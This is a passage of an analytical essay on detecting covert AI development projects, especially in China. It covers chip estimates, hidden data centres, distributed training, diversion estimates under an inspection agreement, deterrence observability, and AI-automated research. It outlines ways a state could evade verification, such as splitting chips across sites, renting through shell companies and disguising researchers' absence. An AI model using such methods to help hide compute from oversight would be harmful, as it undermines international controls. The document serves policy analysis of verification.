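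An analyst who noticed the chips could have concluded that High-Flyer was able to do serious AI research, but not that it was already building a rival to the American chatbots. Liang said in 2023 that he had wanted to run larger experiments and find a way to describe the entire financial market. This may well have been true when he bought the chips. The purchase looks more revealing now because we know what DeepSeek became.

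National totals are too coarse to reveal a hidden cluster of 50,000 AI chips. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimated that China would have 4.6 million AI chips by the end of 2025 and the United States 14.3 million. The hidden cluster would be about 1 percent of the Chinese figure, probably much less than the error in the estimate. CSIS argues that national totals matter less than whether China can concentrate enough chips for one developer to match the Americans.

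Chips concentrated in one place need a large building, cooling equipment and a strong power supply. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how Epoch AI maps American data centres and their power using satellite images, building permits and local legal documents. A government could exempt its own project from permits, or install the chips in a steelworks that already uses a lot of electricity. An analyst could check whether the steelworks still ships steel.

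Military connections are too common to identify a secret site. Strider, a commercial intelligence company, found that 88 of the 856 organisations involved in building China's AI data centres had a documented tie to the military, the arms industry or an organisation under American sanctions. Strider took these ties as a sign that the construction was meant to serve military objectives from the beginning, but they involve only about 10 percent of the organisations, and a builder that works for the army can also build ordinary data centres.

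Renting computing power avoids construction, but it leaves payment records and a provider who might remember an unusual customer. Scher suggests using financial intelligence to look for such rentals. However, many ordinary customers rent thousands of chips for months, a covert project can split its orders among shell companies, and the provider may not know what a customer is training.

A project that owns its chips can also spread them over many sites. In one family of methods, each site trains its own copy of the model for a while, then the sites average their changes and continue from the result. Because the sites exchange data only occasionally, they can use much slower connections than the chips in an ordinary cluster need. A hundred sites with 5,000 H100-equivalents each would have 500,000 in total, but each site would draw only about 5 megawatts, like many commercial data centres.

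Partly for this reason, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking the chips themselves, which come from a narrow supply chain, instead of hoping to detect secret data centres. Spreading a project across more sites also means that more people could give it away, because every site needs technicians, guards and deliveries.

### How much computing power China could hide

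*AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, recommends that the United States and China agree to locate nearly all AI chips and move them to sites that both can inspect. The group estimates that China could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without the United States getting unambiguous evidence of a violation. It gives a 20 percent chance that the true figure lies outside this range.

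The estimate assumes that China plans the diversion well and begins a year before the agreement, and that the Americans carry out the recommended policies competently. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a summary by a contributor to the scenario, describes the search. Most chips are in giant data centres that are hard to hide. Investigators would trace the others through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC. Auditors at the factories would make sure new chips went only to licensed buyers. According to the summary, the search would locate 98.5 percent of existing chips.

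In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the range of 0.1 to 1.4 percent would be 200,000 to 2.8 million. The lower figure is well below the 660,000 that Juniewicz estimates smugglers had already brought into China by the end of 2025. Hiding the upper figure would mean hiding a large share of China's computing power, 14 percent if China owned a tenth of the world's total.

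"Unambiguous" is a demanding standard, and American officials might find customer records that didn't add up, or a warehouse they couldn't enter, long before they had proof. China could therefore hide less than this without arousing suspicion. It could perhaps hide more today, because no such agreement exists and nobody is auditing both sides' factories. IFP, a Washington think tank, wants American intelligence agencies to develop ways to monitor AI computing without relying on other governments' cooperation.

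The group thinks a hidden project would progress slowly because it would have few chips. One version of the scenario gives it about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25 percent of the world's total, and *Introducing Plan A* says that even with 1.5 percent it would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. How long it takes depends on how many good methods reach it from outside. Because algorithms spread more easily than chips, the group wants the legal projects to improve mainly by using more computing power.

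Overall, the AI Futures Project gives a covert project less than a 10 percent chance of both staying hidden and advancing fast enough to win, and infers that China would not find one worthwhile. A commenter on its blog objected that China might run one anyway, since the agreement would slow the Americans whether or not the hidden project succeeded. This is a good objection, because a country may try even when success is unlikely. The group's members also had different intuitions about covert projects, and they describe their model as a best guess with substantial uncertainty.

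### Whether rivals could see superintelligence coming

Some strategists want governments to act on this kind of evidence. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes that states threaten to sabotage any rival project that comes close to superintelligence, AI that surpasses humans in nearly every domain. The threat is meant to deter states from using such AI to seize dominance. This arrangement, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, requires each state to know roughly how far its rivals have got.

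The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold doubts that either side would know about the other's progress. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), he argues that chips and data centres are unreliable measures of progress because a new algorithm could matter just as much. A breakthrough might come too quickly for spies to report it, and the relevant work might be under way at many laboratories at once. Spying could also make the conflict worse, because an agent who can observe a rival's progress can often steal its methods too. Lohn (2026) testified in April that the Chinese Communist Party seems to treat hacking as one of many tools for acquiring American technology, alongside buying data and intercepting it in transit.

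Arnold thinks that missing a secret project and raising a false alarm could both be disastrous. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, the Americans might mistake this for a race to superintelligence and attack. If the Americans overlooked a powerful new model design, they might respond too late. Suppose 5 percent of such stockpiles are for superintelligence, and the Americans have evidence that is four times as likely to appear if a stockpile is for superintelligence as if it isn't. The probability that the stockpile is for superintelligence is then about 17 percent, so a government that attacked on that basis would be wrong about five times in six. It might attack anyway if it thought that missing a real project would end its independence.

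Arnold's main example of a surprise is DeepSeek's R1, but it supports his argument less than he suggests. Officials in Washington could have read about much of the work behind R1 beforehand, which they could not do with a covert project.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that poor visibility is a danger of any race to superintelligence, with or without their proposal. They also think projects are quite exposed, because frontier development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily, and security at most laboratories is so lax that well-resourced states can access their information. As for speed, they say most projections give months to years between AI systems taking over all AI research and the arrival of superintelligence. They hope inspections will eventually supplement espionage.

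They are right that their proposal does not create the problem, but the proposal still depends on solving it. A large data centre shows that a country has computing power, but not how the country is using it. Months of warning are useful only to a rival who learns that the process has begun. Their best argument is lax security, because a spy inside a laboratory could report on results as well as chips. But Arnold thinks Chinese laboratories are much harder to infiltrate than Western ones, and any developer could make spying harder by improving its security.

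### Beijing Military City

In early 2025 the Financial Times reported on a construction site of about 1,500 acres near Beijing, where satellite images showed signs of underground building. In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, Webster accepts that the site is probably a fortified command centre. He suggests that it may also, or even mainly, hide a data centre for developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.

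The size of the site and the digging are observations. It is reasonable to infer a command centre from them, but the data centre is conjecture. Webster acknowledges that his preliminary, non-specialist review found no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there. He adds that China would try to conceal any evidence of such a program, which is probably true but is not a reason to suspect that one exists.

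| What an analyst might find | If it is only a command centre | If it also hides a large AI data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Deep excavation, guards and secrecy | Expected | Expected |
| A power supply of hundreds of megawatts | Unlikely | Hard to avoid |
| Cooling equipment that runs at high load all year | A modest amount | A great deal |
| Deliveries of AI servers | Some | Tens of thousands of chips or more |
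| AI researchers moving nearby | Few | Perhaps few, since they can work from elsewhere |

The digging and secrecy fit a hidden AI project and a command centre equally well, so they don't change the probability of either. Power and cooling are the best things to check. Backup generators alone would not distinguish the two, because a command centre needs them too.

The starting probability of a hidden Chinese AGI program is disputed. Chan (2026) told a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers want to use AI throughout the economy and are not aiming for AGI. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* takes the contrary view and describes initiatives in Wuhan that support progress towards general AI. These initiatives show that some Chinese institutions want AGI, but because they are public, they don't show that the government is hiding a program.

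Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20 percent chance that China has a secret AGI data centre, and a one in four chance that it would be at a particular site. Her starting estimate for that site is 5 percent. She then asks specialists to study the site's power lines and cooling, which gives them a 70 percent chance of finding suspicious signs if the data centre is there and a 20 percent chance if it is not. If they find nothing, her estimate falls to about 2 percent. An amateur might have only a 30 percent chance of finding signs of a real data centre, so if the amateur found nothing, her estimate would still be above 4 percent.

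She could also check the Chinese military's tenders. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* found them strikingly explicit, even about sensitive technology. She would learn more from a tender for industrial cooling at the site than from another photograph of the hole.

### When AI systems do the research

Much of this evidence depends on a project needing human experts. AI companies are trying to automate the work of their own researchers, and Scher expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share, perhaps all, of AI research by the time any international ban takes effect. A covert project would then need computing power but few or no specialists.

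Replacing project staff with AI systems would weaken the evidence from staff and whistleblowers. Suppose each person on a project has a 1 percent chance of exposing it in a given year. With 300 people, the chance that at least one exposes it is about 95 percent. If AI systems replace nine-tenths of them, leaving 30, the chance falls to about 26 percent. A project of 30 people could also recruit without advertising, and it would cause no noticeable cluster of departures.

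Hiring by known companies would also become harder to interpret. A developer that stops recruiting researchers in a subject may have lost interest in it, or its AI systems may be doing the work. AI could also help disguise a scientist's disappearance. A physicist who joined a weapons laboratory in 1942 had little time to write ordinary papers, but an AI system could keep writing plausible ones in a recruited researcher's name.

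A project that replaced people with AI would still leave physical traces, because AI systems that do research need chips and electricity. It might need more of both, which would make it easier to find. But running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training a leading one, so a group that stole or downloaded a capable model could do a lot of research with a small cluster. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest challenge for any ban, especially once AI systems can do research well.

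Automation would also help inspectors. Closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than closely monitoring people, and on chips that inspectors already monitor, software could check whether a model was being used for forbidden research. This would not work on hidden chips. But developers who found a better training method on a small hidden cluster would be tempted to use it on a large one, and the largest clusters are the most likely to be under inspection. Reviewers there could look for training code that uses an undeclared method.
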